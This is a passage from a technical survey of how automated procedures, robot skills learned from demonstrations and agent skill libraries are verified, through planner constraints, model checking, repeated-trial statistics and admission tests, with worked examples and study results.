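The goal may leave out things the user cares about. In *The First Law of Robotics (a Call to Arms)*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) argued that society would reject autonomous agents without a credible way of making them safe. They wanted agents to obey a version of Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human being, and proposed giving the planner two kinds of constraint along with its goal. A "dont-disturb" constraint forbids the agent from ever making a condition false. A "restore" constraint lets the agent make a condition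 false temporarily, as long as it is true again at the end.

A planner might cancel a dinner to free the evening for a concert. To prevent this, its user could put a dont-disturb constraint on the calendar. The user could also put a restore constraint on the phone's ringer, which the planner may silence during a call. If a step threatens a protected condition, the planner can look for extra steps that remove the threat, such as copying a file before overwriting it. Dont-disturb constraints override the goal, while restore constraints do not, so the planner would fail to get tickets if the only way to get them were to cancel the dinner.

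Hall cites this work in his objection about unstated goals. The constraints reduce the problem, but each one protects only a condition that somebody thought of. A constraint on the calendar doesn't stop the planner from spending the rent money. Forbidding all side effects wouldn't work either, because the user accepts some of them, such as paying for a ticket.

### Searching every state

Model checking examines a procedure that already exists, however the system acquired it. Someone describes the procedure and its surroundings as a set of states and the transitions between them, and writes the required property in temporal logic. A model checker then visits every state the procedure can reach. If it finds a violation, it reports the sequence of transitions that leads to it, called a counterexample.

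The ticket assistant is small enough to check by hand. Its program stores the quoted price in one variable and the amount the agency finally charges in another. As printed in the patent, it rejects any quote above $100. Real prices would give far too many states, but three values are enough for the quote (none yet, at most $100, above $100) and three for the charge (none yet, reasonable, excessive). "Reasonable" here means at most 10% more than the quoted total. With eight steps, there are 8 × 3 × 3 = 72 combinations. If nobody hangs up early, the program can reach 13 of them:

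| State | Step | Quote | Charge | Next states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ask for grand tier seats | None | None | 2 or 3 |
| 2 | Ask grand tier price | None | None | 7 or 4 |
| 3 | Ask for orchestra seats | None | None | 5 or 8 |
| 4 | Ask for orchestra seats | Above $100 | None | 6 or 9 |
| 5 | Ask orchestra price | None | None | 7 or 9 |
| 6 | Ask orchestra price | Above $100 | None | 7 or 9 |
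| 7 | Place order | At most $100 | None | 10 or 11 |
| 8 | Give up | None | None | End |
| 9 | Give up | Above $100 | None | End |
| 10 | Get confirmation number | At most $100 | Reasonable | 12 |
| 11 | Get confirmation number | At most $100 | Excessive | 13 |
| 12 | Authorise payment | At most $100 | Reasonable | End |
| 13 | Authorise payment | At most $100 | Excessive | End |

Suppose the user wants the assistant to pay only if the quoted price was at most $100. In temporal logic, G means "in every state from now on", so the property is

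G (paying → quote ≤ 100)

The checker starts at state 1, follows the transitions to states 2 and 3, and continues until it finds no new states. The assistant pays only in states 12 and 13, and the quote is at most $100 in both. The property is therefore true of every call the model allows.

But the user also doesn't want to pay an excessive charge, and the proof does not cover this. The property would be

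G (paying → charge is reasonable)

State 13 violates the second property, and the shortest counterexample is the path 1, 2, 7, 11, 13. On this path, the agency has grand tier seats, quotes $95, and charges $4,000, and the assistant pays. If the user adds the rule against high service charges from Hall's ticket run, the assistant gives up after state 11 instead of paying. It can then no longer reach state 13, so the checker can prove the second property too.

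The first proof was valid but didn't reveal this fault. A user who thinks of writing the second property probably already suspects a problem, whereas Hall's generalised fragments revealed the missing check to a user who hadn't asked about it. But temporal properties can describe a whole call. For example, "After placing an order, never place another" is written G (ordering → X G ¬ordering), where X means "in the next state" and ¬ means "not". A user can't establish this by approving transitions one by one.

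Realistic procedures have many more states, because each additional yes-or-no variable can double the number. The benchmark systems in *Validating the Correctness of Reactive Systems Specifications Through Systematic Exploration* have between 10⁶ and 10¹⁶ reachable states. Visiting 10¹⁶ states one at a time would take almost four months at a billion states per second. Software that checks such systems therefore often uses binary decision diagrams, which represent large sets of states compactly and let the software process a whole set in one operation.

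### Checking a robot's manners

*Authoring and Verifying Human-Robot Interactions*, by Porfirio, Sauppé and colleagues, describes RoVer, a 2018 tool that lets people who design conversations for robots use model checking. Designers assemble a program from ready-made blocks such as "greet", "ask", "hand over" and "wait". Blocks in the same group run in parallel, and arrows connect the groups. An arrow may depend on whether the person is ready, busy or unavailable. RoVer translates the diagram into states and transitions, and the PRISM model checker tests the result against social rules.

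One rule is that the robot must not talk while the human is talking, written G (humanSpeaking → ¬robotSpeaking), where G means "always". Another is that the conversation must eventually reach a farewell, written F Farewell, where F means "at some point". RoVer shows designers a plain-English message instead of these formulas, such as "The interaction does not end with a farewell". For some rules, it also shows which group is at fault.

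Porfirio and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that delivers a package. In an early design, the robot greets the recipient, checks their identity and hands over the package while making a remark. RoVer reports that the robot never says goodbye. It also reports that the robot may repeat its greeting to someone who hasn't responded, because an arrow leads from the greeting group back to itself. The designer adds a farewell and runs it in parallel with a "wait" block. This block prompts the person to speak by default, so RoVer warns that the robot might interrupt them. The designer turns the prompt off and adds a group in which the robot waits silently for attention. The finished design satisfies all the rules. The proof that the robot says goodbye assumes that the person doesn't ignore it forever.

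Nine students with some programming experience used RoVer to design a robot that answers questions at the entrance to a university building. They had a written list of the rules. After they finished, five saw the checker's results, and the other four looked for violations themselves. Both groups then tried to fix the errors they had recorded.

The assisted students counted their own errors more accurately. The average gap between their count and the true number, adjusted for the size of the design, was 0.13, compared with 0.31 for the other group (p = 0.04). This is unsurprising, since they could see the checker's findings. They also said errors were easier to find and understand, but they reported more effort overall (3.70 versus 2.75), which the researchers had not expected. Their designs did not improve significantly more than the other group's.

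The last result may understate what RoVer can do. The checker normally runs continuously, but the researchers turned its feedback off while participants fixed their designs, so they couldn't see whether a repair had worked. Even so, a study of nine people is too small to establish that model checking leads to better robot programs.

RoVer also produces false alarms because it considers everything that could happen, however unlikely. It may report an interruption that would require a very improbable coincidence of timing. Porfirio and colleagues want to add probabilities so designers can see how serious a warning is. Otherwise, designers could start treating warnings the way Claude Code's users treat permission requests.

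### Procedures without readable rules

The participants built their robot programs by hand, but the same kind of check works on a learned procedure with explicit states. For instance, Damas and colleagues' software learned a train controller from scenarios. The controller is a state machine, so a model checker could establish whether it ever opens the doors while the train is moving.

A neural network that has learned a task has no list of rules to translate. VIPER, a method from 2018, approximates a learned policy with a decision tree, which is easier to check. If every path through the tree to the action "order" requires a price of at most $100, the assistant can't order a seat quoted at $120.

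However, the proof covers only the tree. If the assistant still runs on the network, and the two choose the same action in 99.9% of situations, the overpriced seat could be among the remaining 0.1%. The proof applies to the assistant only if it runs on the tree, which may perform the task slightly less well. Proving properties of a whole task also requires a model of how the world responds to each action. That is manageable for a telephone menu with a few possible answers, but much harder for the open web.

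### Contracts for web skills

Lu, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *ContractSkill*, avoid the need for such a model by checking a web agent's skill as it runs. A language model first writes a draft skill, which the software converts into a contract:

s = (g, P, U, Q, R, T)

Here g is the goal, P the preconditions, U the list of steps, Q the postconditions (what must be true afterwards), R the rules for recovering from problems, and T the checks for when to stop. Each step specifies a page element, an action, any input, and assertions to test after the action. A step for buying tickets online might select the quantity box, type "2", and assert that the box contains 2.

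After each action, a program checks the page's address, text, structure and form values. If something fails, it returns the number of the step, the evidence and one of five error codes. The codes cover a missing page element, a page in the wrong state, a failed assertion, an endless loop and an invalid input. The software then tries a small repair to the part that failed. It may replace the description of a page element, correct an input, or add a precondition, postcondition or recovery rule. It keeps a repair only if this raises the score

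J(s) = success − λ × cost − γ × size of the edit

where λ and γ set the penalties for long runs and large changes. In one example, the agent found the right post on a website but stopped there. The repair added the missing click and the answer, and left the rest of the skill alone.

The table shows the percentage of tasks completed on VisualWebArena, which has realistic websites, and MiniWoB, which has simple web exercises.

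| Benchmark and model | No skill | Unrepaired skill | ContractSkill |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisualWebArena, GLM-4.6V | 12.5 | 9.4 | 28.1 |
| VisualWebArena, Qwen3.5-Plus | 28.1 | 10.9 | 37.5 |
| MiniWoB, GLM-4.6V | 61.5 | 66.5 | 77.5 |
| MiniWoB, Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.5 | 60.5 | 81.0 |

On the realistic sites, agents did worse with an unrepaired skill than with no skill. Lu and colleagues attribute this to agents committing to a wrong procedure and no longer exploring. On MiniWoB, letting the model rewrite a failed skill as free text gave only 62.0% and 60.5%, so a second attempt alone doesn't explain the improvement. ContractSkill reached 65.0% and 70.0% without information about which step had failed, and 68.5% and 70.5% with that information but no limit on the size of repairs.

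The MiniWoB results are better evidence than the VisualWebArena percentages, which are hard to reconcile with the reported 100 tasks and three runs. For example, 12.5% of 300 evaluations would be 37.5 successes. All six percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 64, so they may come from a smaller set of tasks.

A more general limitation is that the same verifier guides the repairs and scores the results. Skills repaired to satisfy a check should do better on that check. Higher scores show that the method can reach a given standard, but a user also needs to know whether the standard is right. Unlike the benchmark tasks, a private errand doesn't come with a test of whether it has succeeded.

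Lu and colleagues also gave skills that one model had repaired to the other model. On VisualWebArena, the second model succeeded in 80.4% of cases with these skills, compared with 32.6% with skills it had written itself. At least one of the models had already solved each task, so the 80.4% doesn't indicate how the skills would perform on tasks in general. The result still suggests that a repaired contract contains instructions another model can follow.

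ContractSkill's guarantee is weaker than a model checker's because it covers only the pages the agent visited in a given run. But it is more than many skills have. *Dynamic Agent Skills* compares skill systems and lists ContractSkill as having deterministic checks, while several systems with plain-language skills have only indirect evidence or a judge that applies a rubric.

### Testing the specification

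Small slips can change what a specification means. The paper on RoVer gives the rule against interrupting without brackets, as G humanSpeaking → ¬robotSpeaking. By the usual convention, G then applies only to humanSpeaking, so the formula means "if the human never stops speaking, the robot is silent at the start". A model checker given this formula would approve a robot that constantly interrupts, as long as the human pauses once. RoVer does detect interruptions, so the missing brackets are probably a misprint.

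Dor Ma'ayan, Shahar Maoz and Roey Rozi made a similar mistake while writing an example for their study of specifications. Their delivery robot moves on a 6 × 6 grid and may put a box down only at (0, 0). The rule should have made the robot keep the box whenever its column or its row was not 0. They typed "and" instead of "or", which allowed the robot to drop the box anywhere in column 0 or row 0, a total of 11 squares instead of 1. A program generated from this specification would be provably correct and would leave boxes in the wrong place.

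They found the mistake by watching the program run. Their software generates a small set of scenarios that together include every reachable combination of values for any two variables. The robot has six variables, such as its speed and whether it is carrying a box, which make 15 pairs of variables and 342 pairs of values. The software covered all of these with 21 scenarios and 46 of the more than 8,000 reachable states. In one scenario, the robot dropped a box on the wrong square.

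Another scenario showed the robot carrying a box at speed 3, and the researchers had overlooked that a box falls off at that speed. The specification matched what they had intended, but they had been wrong about the physical robot. This fault depends on only two variables, so a set of scenarios covering all pairs of values was certain to include it. Such a set may miss faults that require a particular combination of three values. Ma'ayan and colleagues cite research in which tests of all pairs typically found between 47% and 97% of the bugs in a system.

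The method was tested by deliberately adding errors to existing specifications. Scenarios that covered all pairs scored 1.7 times as high at detecting these errors as random scenarios. Students in a workshop also used the tool on their own specifications and found bugs they had missed before, including a car that drove in fog and one that crossed a junction at a red light. A person still has to watch each scenario and recognise that something is wrong, because no program has access to what the writer intended.

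Reading the formula is a poor substitute. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL*, asked 55 adults to judge specifications in signal temporal logic for a simple game on a grid. A player wins by reaching a target within 30 steps without coming within one space of an opponent. Each participant saw ten maps, each with a specification, and decided whether every route the specification allowed would win. They earned $2 for each correct answer. On average, they were right 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

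Two of the three groups had to produce example routes before answering, and one of them also received automatic feedback on whether its routes met the specification. The group with feedback scored 67%, the group that produced routes without feedback scored 66%, and the group that only answered scored 62%. These differences were not significant. The specifications had between 43 and 97 symbols, so people may well do better with a specification as short as a price limit.

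These results matter when a language model translates a user's plain request into logic. The user doesn't have to write the formula, but someone still has to confirm that it means what the user asked for. Translating it back into English may not be enough. Hurley and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people judged fewer than half of such specifications correctly, even when they saw them as ordinary language or decision trees. Experts in formal methods did only slightly better than novices. Ma'ayan and colleagues instead show the user a few scenarios in which the formula would allow or forbid something, which seems more promising.

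### Who writes the standard

These methods judge correctness against a written specification, so they apply the same standard every time. A model checker covers every state in its model, while ContractSkill's verifier covers one run. Neither covers wishes that nobody wrote down or facts that the model leaves out, such as the date of the concert.

A specification can still apply after the procedure changes. If the user reorders the questions in the ticket call, the checker can test the same properties on the new version. Relying on past calls doesn't allow this. Specifications work best for requirements that stay the same across many procedures, such as a spending limit or a ban on sharing the user's address. A developer can write and test these once for thousands of users. RoVer's social rules were written in much the same way.

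The method is most likely to fail in practice on personal tasks. These tasks' requirements differ from user to user, and few users can write a temporal formula or tell whether someone else's is right. A user who sees the word "proved" may also stop looking for missing requirements.

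## Running repeated trials: how reliable is a robot skill learned from demonstrations?

A model checker works on explicit states and transitions, but a robot that has learned to pour ice or fold a towel usually has neither. Its skill is stored in the weights of a neural network that turns camera images into arm movements.

*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (Barreiros, Beaulieu and colleagues, 2025) describes such a network, built at the Toyota Research Institute (TRI) for a robot with two arms. The network takes in images from up to six cameras, the positions of the arms and grippers, and a written instruction. It starts from random numbers and turns them, in several steps, into a plan for the next 16 moments, with 20 numbers for each. The robot carries out the plan for the first eight moments, which takes 0.8 seconds, and then the network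 computes a new plan.

Nobody can read a rule from these weights, and a proof that the skill works would need a model of how ice slides out of a cup. Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024) note in *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* that formal methods also usually place strict limits on the policy's structure and complexity. Engineers therefore have the robot attempt the task many times and count its successes.

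### What a count of successes supports

Suppose a robot succeeds in all 50 of its trials. It may still fail now and then, because a slightly unreliable robot can have a lucky run. If its true success rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of 50 successes is p⁵⁰. To get a lower bound with 95% confidence, we find the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

p⁵⁰ = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.942

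Fifty successes in 50 trials support a claim that the robot's success rate is at least about 94%, not that it is 100%. A robot with a lower rate would have less than a 5% chance of succeeding in all 50 trials.

If some trials fail, we add up the chances of every result at least as good as the one observed. For k successes in n trials, the bound is the value of p that solves

Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summed from i = k to n

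where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i trials succeed. For 18 successes in 20 trials, this becomes

190p¹⁸(1 − p)² + 20p¹⁹(1 − p) + p²⁰ = 0.05

and the solution is p ≈ 0.717. This is the Clopper-Pearson bound, which dates from 1934.

| Successes | Observed rate | Lower bound at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 100% | 55% |
| 18 of 20 | 90% | 72% |
| 45 of 50 | 90% | 80% |
| 50 of 50 | 100% | 94% |
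| 299 of 299 | 100% | 99% |

The 95% confidence level means that if many testers calculated bounds this way, at least 95% of them would get a bound no higher than the true success rate. Even a correct bound of 94% may be too low for everyday use. A robot that succeeds 94.2% of the time and does its task once a day has an 83% chance of failing at least once in 30 days.

The calculation assumes that each trial is an independent draw from the conditions in which people will use the robot. Vincent and colleagues advise testers to decide before the first trial how to choose starting conditions and how many trials to run. They warn against continuing until enough trials have succeeded, and against testing while conditions change, for example as the sun sets.

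Selective reporting can make a robot seem more reliable than it is. A robot that succeeds half the time has only a 3% chance of succeeding five times in a row. But if a tester runs 20 batches of five trials, there is a 47% chance that at least one batch is perfect. Reporting only that batch would give a lower bound of 55% on the success rate, when the true rate is 50%.

### Testing under changed conditions

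Vincent and colleagues use a slightly tighter bound, which adds a random number U between 0 and 1 to the count of successes. Setting U to 0 gives the Clopper-Pearson bound. For a perfect run of 50 trials, the formula becomes p = (0.05/(1 − U))^(1/50), so U = 0.5 gives 95.5%. If U is above 0.95, the bound is 100%. The method still has the right error rate over many uses, but two testers with identical results can get different bounds. Someone deciding whether to rely on one robot might therefore reasonably prefer the Clopper-Pearson bound.

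They tested their method on five simulated tasks, including lifting a cube and hanging up a tool. After training a policy for each task, they changed colours in the scene. They estimated each task's true success rate from 1,000 trials, then calculated 100 bounds per task, using 40 trials for each bound. For each task, 90 to 97 of the 100 bounds were correct, close to the intended 95.

Some colour changes affected performance much more than others, and the researchers couldn't explain why. Performance dropped sharply when the can was lime green and the floor was beige, but a blue cube made little difference to the lifting task. Testing changes is therefore more reliable than guessing which ones are harmless.

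Another test used a real robot that had learned to pour ice from a red cup into a sink, with no other objects on the table during training. With another red object in view, it succeeded in only 4 of 50 trials (lower bound on the success rate: 3.5%), often because it failed to grasp the cup. With other objects in view, none of them red, it succeeded in 38 of 50 (lower bound: 64.1%). A user who needed a success rate of at least 60% could accept the robot for the second setting but not the first.

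The method also works for a continuous score, such as how much ice the robot delivers. It puts an upper bound on the share of attempts that fall below any given score. With 50 trials, a standard version of the formula adds √(−ln 0.05/(2 × 50)) ≈ 17 percentage points to the observed share. If 4% of trials delivered less than half the ice, the true share could be as high as 21%. This bound is more informative than an average, which can look good even if a few attempts go very badly.

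### Blind trials at Toyota

Barreiros and colleagues tested whether training a network on many tasks makes it better at each one. They trained a network on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, fine-tuned it on a single task, and compared it with networks trained from scratch on that task alone. The tasks ranged from putting a kiwi fruit in the centre of a table to coring and slicing an apple.

The study used 50 real trials for each combination of task, policy and conditions. The operator didn't know which policy was controlling the robot, and trials of different policies were interleaved in random order. Before each trial, the operator arranged the objects to match an image overlaid on the camera view, so that every policy started from the same arrangements. In all, the study reports 1,800 real trials and over 47,000 simulated ones.

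On average, the fine-tuned networks did better than those trained from scratch, both in simulation and on real robots. The advantage was clearer when conditions changed. Among 16 simulated tasks from the original training, the fine-tuned networks were significantly better at 3 under familiar conditions and at 10 when the researchers changed details such as lighting, surface textures and camera positions. Success rates still fell on most tasks after these changes.

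Some surprising failures did not show in the averages. In simulated trials of turning a cup upside down, the fine-tuned network succeeded only 33.5% of the time under familiar conditions. In 89 of 200 trials, the robot never left its starting position. The researchers did not see this behaviour under the changed conditions. A good average over many skills is weak evidence about any one of them, so a user who wants to know about one skill needs trials of that skill.

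Scoring was another source of error. A separate group of people rechecked about 27% of nearly 2,700 real trials and found a 2.3% discrepancy in the success scores. A discrepancy that small hardly matters for tasks with a success rate of around 50%, which the researchers were aiming for. But if a robot really succeeded 99% of the time, scoring mistakes could outnumber its failures.

Barreiros and colleagues warn that many robotics papers may be measuring statistical noise because they run too few trials. Researchers are reluctant to run more because real trials are expensive. After their own evaluation, Barreiros and colleagues discovered that a programming error had scaled some of the training data incorrectly. Repeating the real trials would have cost too much, so they checked the effect in simulation. Correcting the error made little difference under familiar conditions but improved performance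 under changed ones.

### Stopping early when comparing two policies

A user who retrains a robot may want to know whether the new version is better than the old one. An ordinary statistical test requires the number of trials to be fixed in advance. If the result is unclear, the user can't just add more trials and repeat the test, because each repeat is another chance to find a difference by luck.

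*Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) introduces STEP, a test that lets the tester check the results repeatedly as trials are run. The tester first chooses a maximum number of trials and an acceptable chance of a false finding, such as 5%. STEP spreads that chance evenly over the trials, so with a maximum of 50 trials per policy, each pair of trials adds 0.1 percentage points to the allowed chance of a false finding.

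Before the experiment, a program lists every possible count of successes for the two policies after each pair of trials. It marks as many of these results as possible as grounds for stopping, while keeping the total chance of a false finding within the limit set for that point. It calculates that chance for the hardest case, in which the policies are equally good. During the experiment, the tester only has to look up whether to stop.

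| Comparison on a real robot | Success rates | Maximum trials per policy | Trials per policy before stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding a towel, after less or more training | 56% and 92% | 50 | 19 |
| Cleaning up a spill, with unfamiliar or familiar objects | 28% and 80% | 50 | 8 |
| Putting a carrot on a plate, with distracting objects more or less often | 59% and 68% | 100 | No decision |
| Putting a carrot on a plate, with two different policies | 68% and 76% | 100 | No decision |

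Large differences were easy to detect, but 100 trials per policy were too few to detect differences of 8 or 9 percentage points. Snyder and colleagues calculate that, if the observed rates were the true ones, the carrot comparisons would need a maximum of about 500 trials, which they note is ten times the usual number. Many small improvements reported in robotics could therefore be due to chance.

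The towel trials used only five starting arrangements, each repeated ten times. They are good evidence that more training helped with those five, but much weaker evidence about any other arrangement than 50 trials of 50 different arrangements would be. STEP cannot correct for this because it receives only the list of successes and failures.

### How well a simulator stands in for the robot

Simulated trials take much less work, so Barreiros and colleagues could run 200 of them for each task, policy and set of conditions. A program judges success from the positions of the objects, for example by checking whether an apple is close enough to the centre of a bin. If a policy succeeded in all 200 trials, the lower bound on its success rate in the simulator would be 98.5%, but the real robot might do better or worse.

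The researchers tested three tasks in simulation and on a real robot, with matching starting arrangements. Every policy did better on the real robot at two of them, turning a mug the right way up and moving the kiwi fruit. The researchers had expected higher success rates in simulation, where there is less uncertainty.

A time limit probably caused the mug result. The simulator stopped each trial after a fixed time, while a person decided when to end the real ones. When the researchers applied the same limit to the real trials, the success rate was similarly low. They could not explain the difference for the kiwi fruit. They hadn't tried to match the simulator to the robot exactly, and three tasks are too few to estimate how well simulated results predict real ones in general.

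Comparisons between policies may carry over from simulation to the real robot better than absolute success rates do. Fine-tuned networks beat those trained from scratch in both settings. But the network without fine-tuning did about as well as the single-task networks in simulation and worse than them on the real robot under familiar conditions. This discrepancy may not come from the simulator, because the simulated comparison covered 16 tasks and the real one only three.

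Some engineers replace the hand-built simulator with a learned world model, a neural network that predicts the result of each action. This saves them from building every scene, but they still need real trials to check the predictions. The model may also be least accurate in situations missing from its training data, which are often the ones testers most want to try.

### Were there enough demonstrations?

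Before running any trials, a teacher can ask whether the demonstrations covered the task. Sena and Howard (2019), in *Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration*, define this in terms of three sets. B contains all the cases of the task that the robot should handle, R the cases it can handle after teaching, and b the demonstrations. The undemonstrated states are

B \ (R ∪ b)

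These are the cases that the teacher didn't demonstrate and that the robot can't work out from the other demonstrations. Two further measures describe the teaching:

efficacy = |R ∩ B| / |B|

efficiency = efficacy / |b|

In the first experiment, people with no background in robotics guided a small robot arm by hand through a maze. The software then generated a path from each of 140 points in the starting area and checked whether each path reached the goal without leaving the permitted space. Efficacy is the share of paths that succeed, and efficiency is efficacy divided by the number of demonstrations. If five demonstrations produce 112 good paths, efficacy is 112/140 = 0.8 and efficiency is 0.8/5 = 0.16. If three more demonstrations raise the number of good paths to 126, efficacy rises to 0.9 but efficiency falls to 0.11. Efficacy should therefore matter more to someone who will depend on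 the robot.

One form of feedback showed the teacher good paths in green and bad ones in red. In two experiments, with 30 and 36 participants, feedback and guidance based on these measures improved teaching efficiency by about 169% to 180% over unguided teaching. This suggests that novices struggle to tell what a robot has yet to learn.

Testing a grid of starting points can also find failures that random trials miss. If the robot fails only in a corner that makes up 2% of the starting area, there is a 36% chance that 50 random trials will all start outside it. A grid of 140 points would probably include two or three in that corner. But a grid is practical only when a few numbers can describe the starting conditions, which they can't for a robot that might pour ice in any kitchen.

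Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, have the robot estimate for itself whether it has seen enough. Their method treats the demonstrator's goal as an unknown reward function. It assumes that people usually choose good actions but sometimes make mistakes. The probability of demonstrating action a in state s is proportional to

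exp(β × Q(s, a))

where Q(s, a) is the total reward the demonstrator can expect after taking that action and then acting as well as possible. A higher β means fewer mistakes. The software uses this formula to draw a sample of reward functions that could plausibly explain the demonstrations.

For each sampled goal, the software calculates how much the robot's current policy would lose compared with the best policy, as a share of what random behaviour would lose:

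loss = (V_best − V_robot) / (V_best − V_random)

If the best policy is worth 100 points, the robot's policy 84 and random behaviour 20, the robot's loss is (100 − 84)/(100 − 20) = 0.2. The software sorts the losses from smallest to largest and takes a value near the high end. To be 95% confident about the 95th percentile of 1,000 losses, it uses the 961st instead of the 950th, which allows for sampling error. The robot asks for more demonstrations until this value is below a limit the user chooses.

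Trinh and colleagues compared this with two simpler stopping rules. One stops when the robot's policy hasn't changed for several demonstrations, but it often stopped too early because a run of similar demonstrations may leave a poor policy unchanged. The other sets some demonstrations aside and stops when the robot's choices match them, which was more accurate but required more demonstrations.

Eleven people then taught simulated robots to cross a grid and to drive, with a loss limit of 0.3. The new method needed demonstrations in 22% of states on the grid and 25% in the driving task, compared with 45% to 69% for the simpler rules. Participants rated its final policies higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. On average, 14% of the participants' demonstrations on the grid and 8% in the driving task were not the best choice for the goal. In a separate simulation, the method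 wrongly classed the teaching as sufficient in under 5% of cases as long as fewer than about 20% of demonstrations were flawed.

The bound depends on the robot considering the right kinds of goal. Trinh and colleagues assume, as Brown and colleagues did for their driving test, that the robot and the demonstrator use the same features. A robot with no feature for spilled water may therefore report that it is ready while it still spills water. The method also assumes that the robot can carry out its learned policy. A low estimated loss is a good reason to stop teaching and start trials, but it can't show whether the gripper will hold a wet cup.

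### What a success rate leaves out

In real trials, a person watches the robot and judges whether it succeeded, while simulations apply a rule about where objects end up. Both methods usually score each attempt as a whole. Snyder and colleagues define success as reaching one of a set of acceptable end states, so two attempts that finish in the same state get the same score. A robot that slices an apple neatly and one that first swings the knife across the space where a person might stand would both succeed.

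Barreiros and colleagues reduce this problem by having observers answer questions about each attempt, including whether the robot dropped something. A tester could go further and count an attempt as a success only if it was also safe. If a robot completed all 50 trials but did something dangerous in 5 of them, the lower bound on its success rate would fall from 94% to 80%. This works only if the observer recognises the danger, which is harder when nothing is in the robot's way.

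Rare failures are hard to rule out even if every trial is judged correctly. It takes 299 trials without a failure to support a success rate of 99%. Supporting 99.9% takes 2,995, which is more than all the real trials reported in the TRI study. A single failure raises the number needed for 99% from 299 to 473. A 99% success rate may be plenty for a robot that sorts fruit, but for one that handles knives near people, repeated trials are unlikely to provide enough evidence on their own.

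The bound also stops applying when conditions differ from those in the trials. The ice-pouring robot's success rate had a lower bound of 64% when no other red object was in view. Suppose its owner has a second red object on the table 30% of the time. Using the observed success rates of 76% without a second red object and 8% with one, overall success would be about 0.7 × 76% + 0.3 × 8% ≈ 56%. This is below the bound, which was calculated correctly but only for scenes with no other red object.

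Retraining also requires new trials. Barreiros and colleagues point out that their uncertainty estimates apply to one trained network and don't account for differences between training runs. A network retrained on the same demonstrations could behave differently, so anyone maintaining a library of tested robot skills would have to repeat the tests after every update. Hall's software could carry approvals over to a repaired ticket procedure by comparing the old and new rules, but testers can't compare two sets of neural network weights this way.

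## Testing a skill before it enters an agent's library: from Voyager to verified traces

Agents based on language models, unlike Toyota's robots, can store their skills outside the model, where people can inspect and correct them. But one bad skill can mislead every agent that uses the library. Many systems therefore have an admission check, a test that a new skill must pass before it enters the library.

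### Skills as functions and folders

Some agents store a skill as a function, a short program they can call by name. Others use a folder with a file named SKILL.md. The file starts with a name and a description, followed by instructions in ordinary language, and the folder may contain scripts and reference material. An agent first sees only the names and descriptions of its skills, and reads the instructions when a skill seems to fit the task. A folder for the ticket assistant might hold a description ("buys concert tickets by telephone"), the order in which to ask about seats, and a script that checks the total price.

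Anthropic published this format as an open standard in December 2025 and, according to *Learning by Doing*, donated it to the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation in October 2026. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can both load such folders. The format specifies how to package and load a skill, but not how an agent should learn one or who should check it. People still write most skills by hand, but a growing number of systems let the agent write them. After the agent attempts a task, a language model turns the record of the attempt into a general procedure, replacing details such as names with placeholders, and proposes it for the library.

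### Voyager's second opinion

In 2023, Guanzhi Wang, Yuqi Xie and colleagues built Voyager, an early agent that kept a library of skills. It played the video game Minecraft using GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. Voyager prompted GPT-4 to propose a task, such as making a wooden pickaxe, and then prompted it separately to write a program for that task. It ran the program in the game and sent any errors back to GPT-4, which revised the code.

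A separate call to GPT-4 then checked whether the player's state, including its inventory, showed that the task was done. If it did, Voyager stored the program in its library for later programs to use. If not, the call returned an explanation of what was missing, and the agent tried again.

Without this judgement, Voyager discovered 73% fewer kinds of item, a bigger loss than from removing any other type of feedback. Besides controlling what entered the library, the judgement guided repairs and determined when the agent moved on to a new task, so the 73% drop doesn't show how much harm bad programs in the library would have done. Success was also easy to judge because Minecraft gives an exact list of what the player is carrying, which few tasks outside a game provide.

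### Running a new skill again

Voyager judged each program by the run it was written for. Agent Skill Induction, a 2025 method for agents that use websites, adds another run. After a successful attempt, a language model turns the reusable parts, such as the clicks and typing in a product search, into a program. The agent then repeats the task using that program. The program enters the library only if a language model judges that the task succeeded again, the agent used the new program, and each use changed something on the page.

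On WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on realistic websites, this agent's success rate was, in relative terms, 23.5% higher than that of an agent without skills and 11.3% higher than that of an agent that stored its lessons as text. *Dynamic Agent Skills* attributes part of the advantage over text to the second run. Storing skills as programs may also contribute, because a program carries out a whole search in one step, while an agent has to interpret text and may misread it.

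Repeating the task catches mistakes in turning the attempt into a program, such as a missing click, but not details that should have become placeholders. For example, a ticket program that always selects Saturday will pass a test that repeats the original Saturday purchase.

ASPIRE, a 2026 system in which coding agents write and repair robot programs, has a fresh agent reproduce a repair before the library accepts it. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this kind of work with an invented example. A gripper closes on air beside the handle of a moka pot. The agent compares images taken before and after the grasp and finds that its program aimed at the centre of the pot. It changes the target to the handle, tries the program from 50 starting states, and writes a note about the fix for other agents. The first agent might succeed because it remembers something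 it left out of the note. A fresh agent doesn't have that memory, so its attempt is a better test of what the library would store.

On LIBERO-PRO, a benchmark that alters familiar robot tasks, ASPIRE's average success rate rose from 14% to 62% when the agent had both a skill library and an engine that records each action and reruns repairs. This gain combines the effects of the library and the engine, so it provides little evidence about the admission check.

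Running a skill is also useful only if something can tell whether it succeeded. Li and colleagues cite a test of 13 automatic judges of robot tasks. The best had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of successes a judge accepts and the share of failures it rejects. In another system, about a quarter of the failed attempts researchers analysed involved either a success condition missing from the robot's instructions or a test that contradicted those instructions.

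### A verifier that writes stricter tests

*CoEvoSkills* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses one language-model session to write a skill and another, the verifier, to write tests for the skill's output. The verifier is given the instructions, the input files and the output, but not the skill or the reasoning behind it. This should make it less likely to pass a faulty output because of the first session's reasons.

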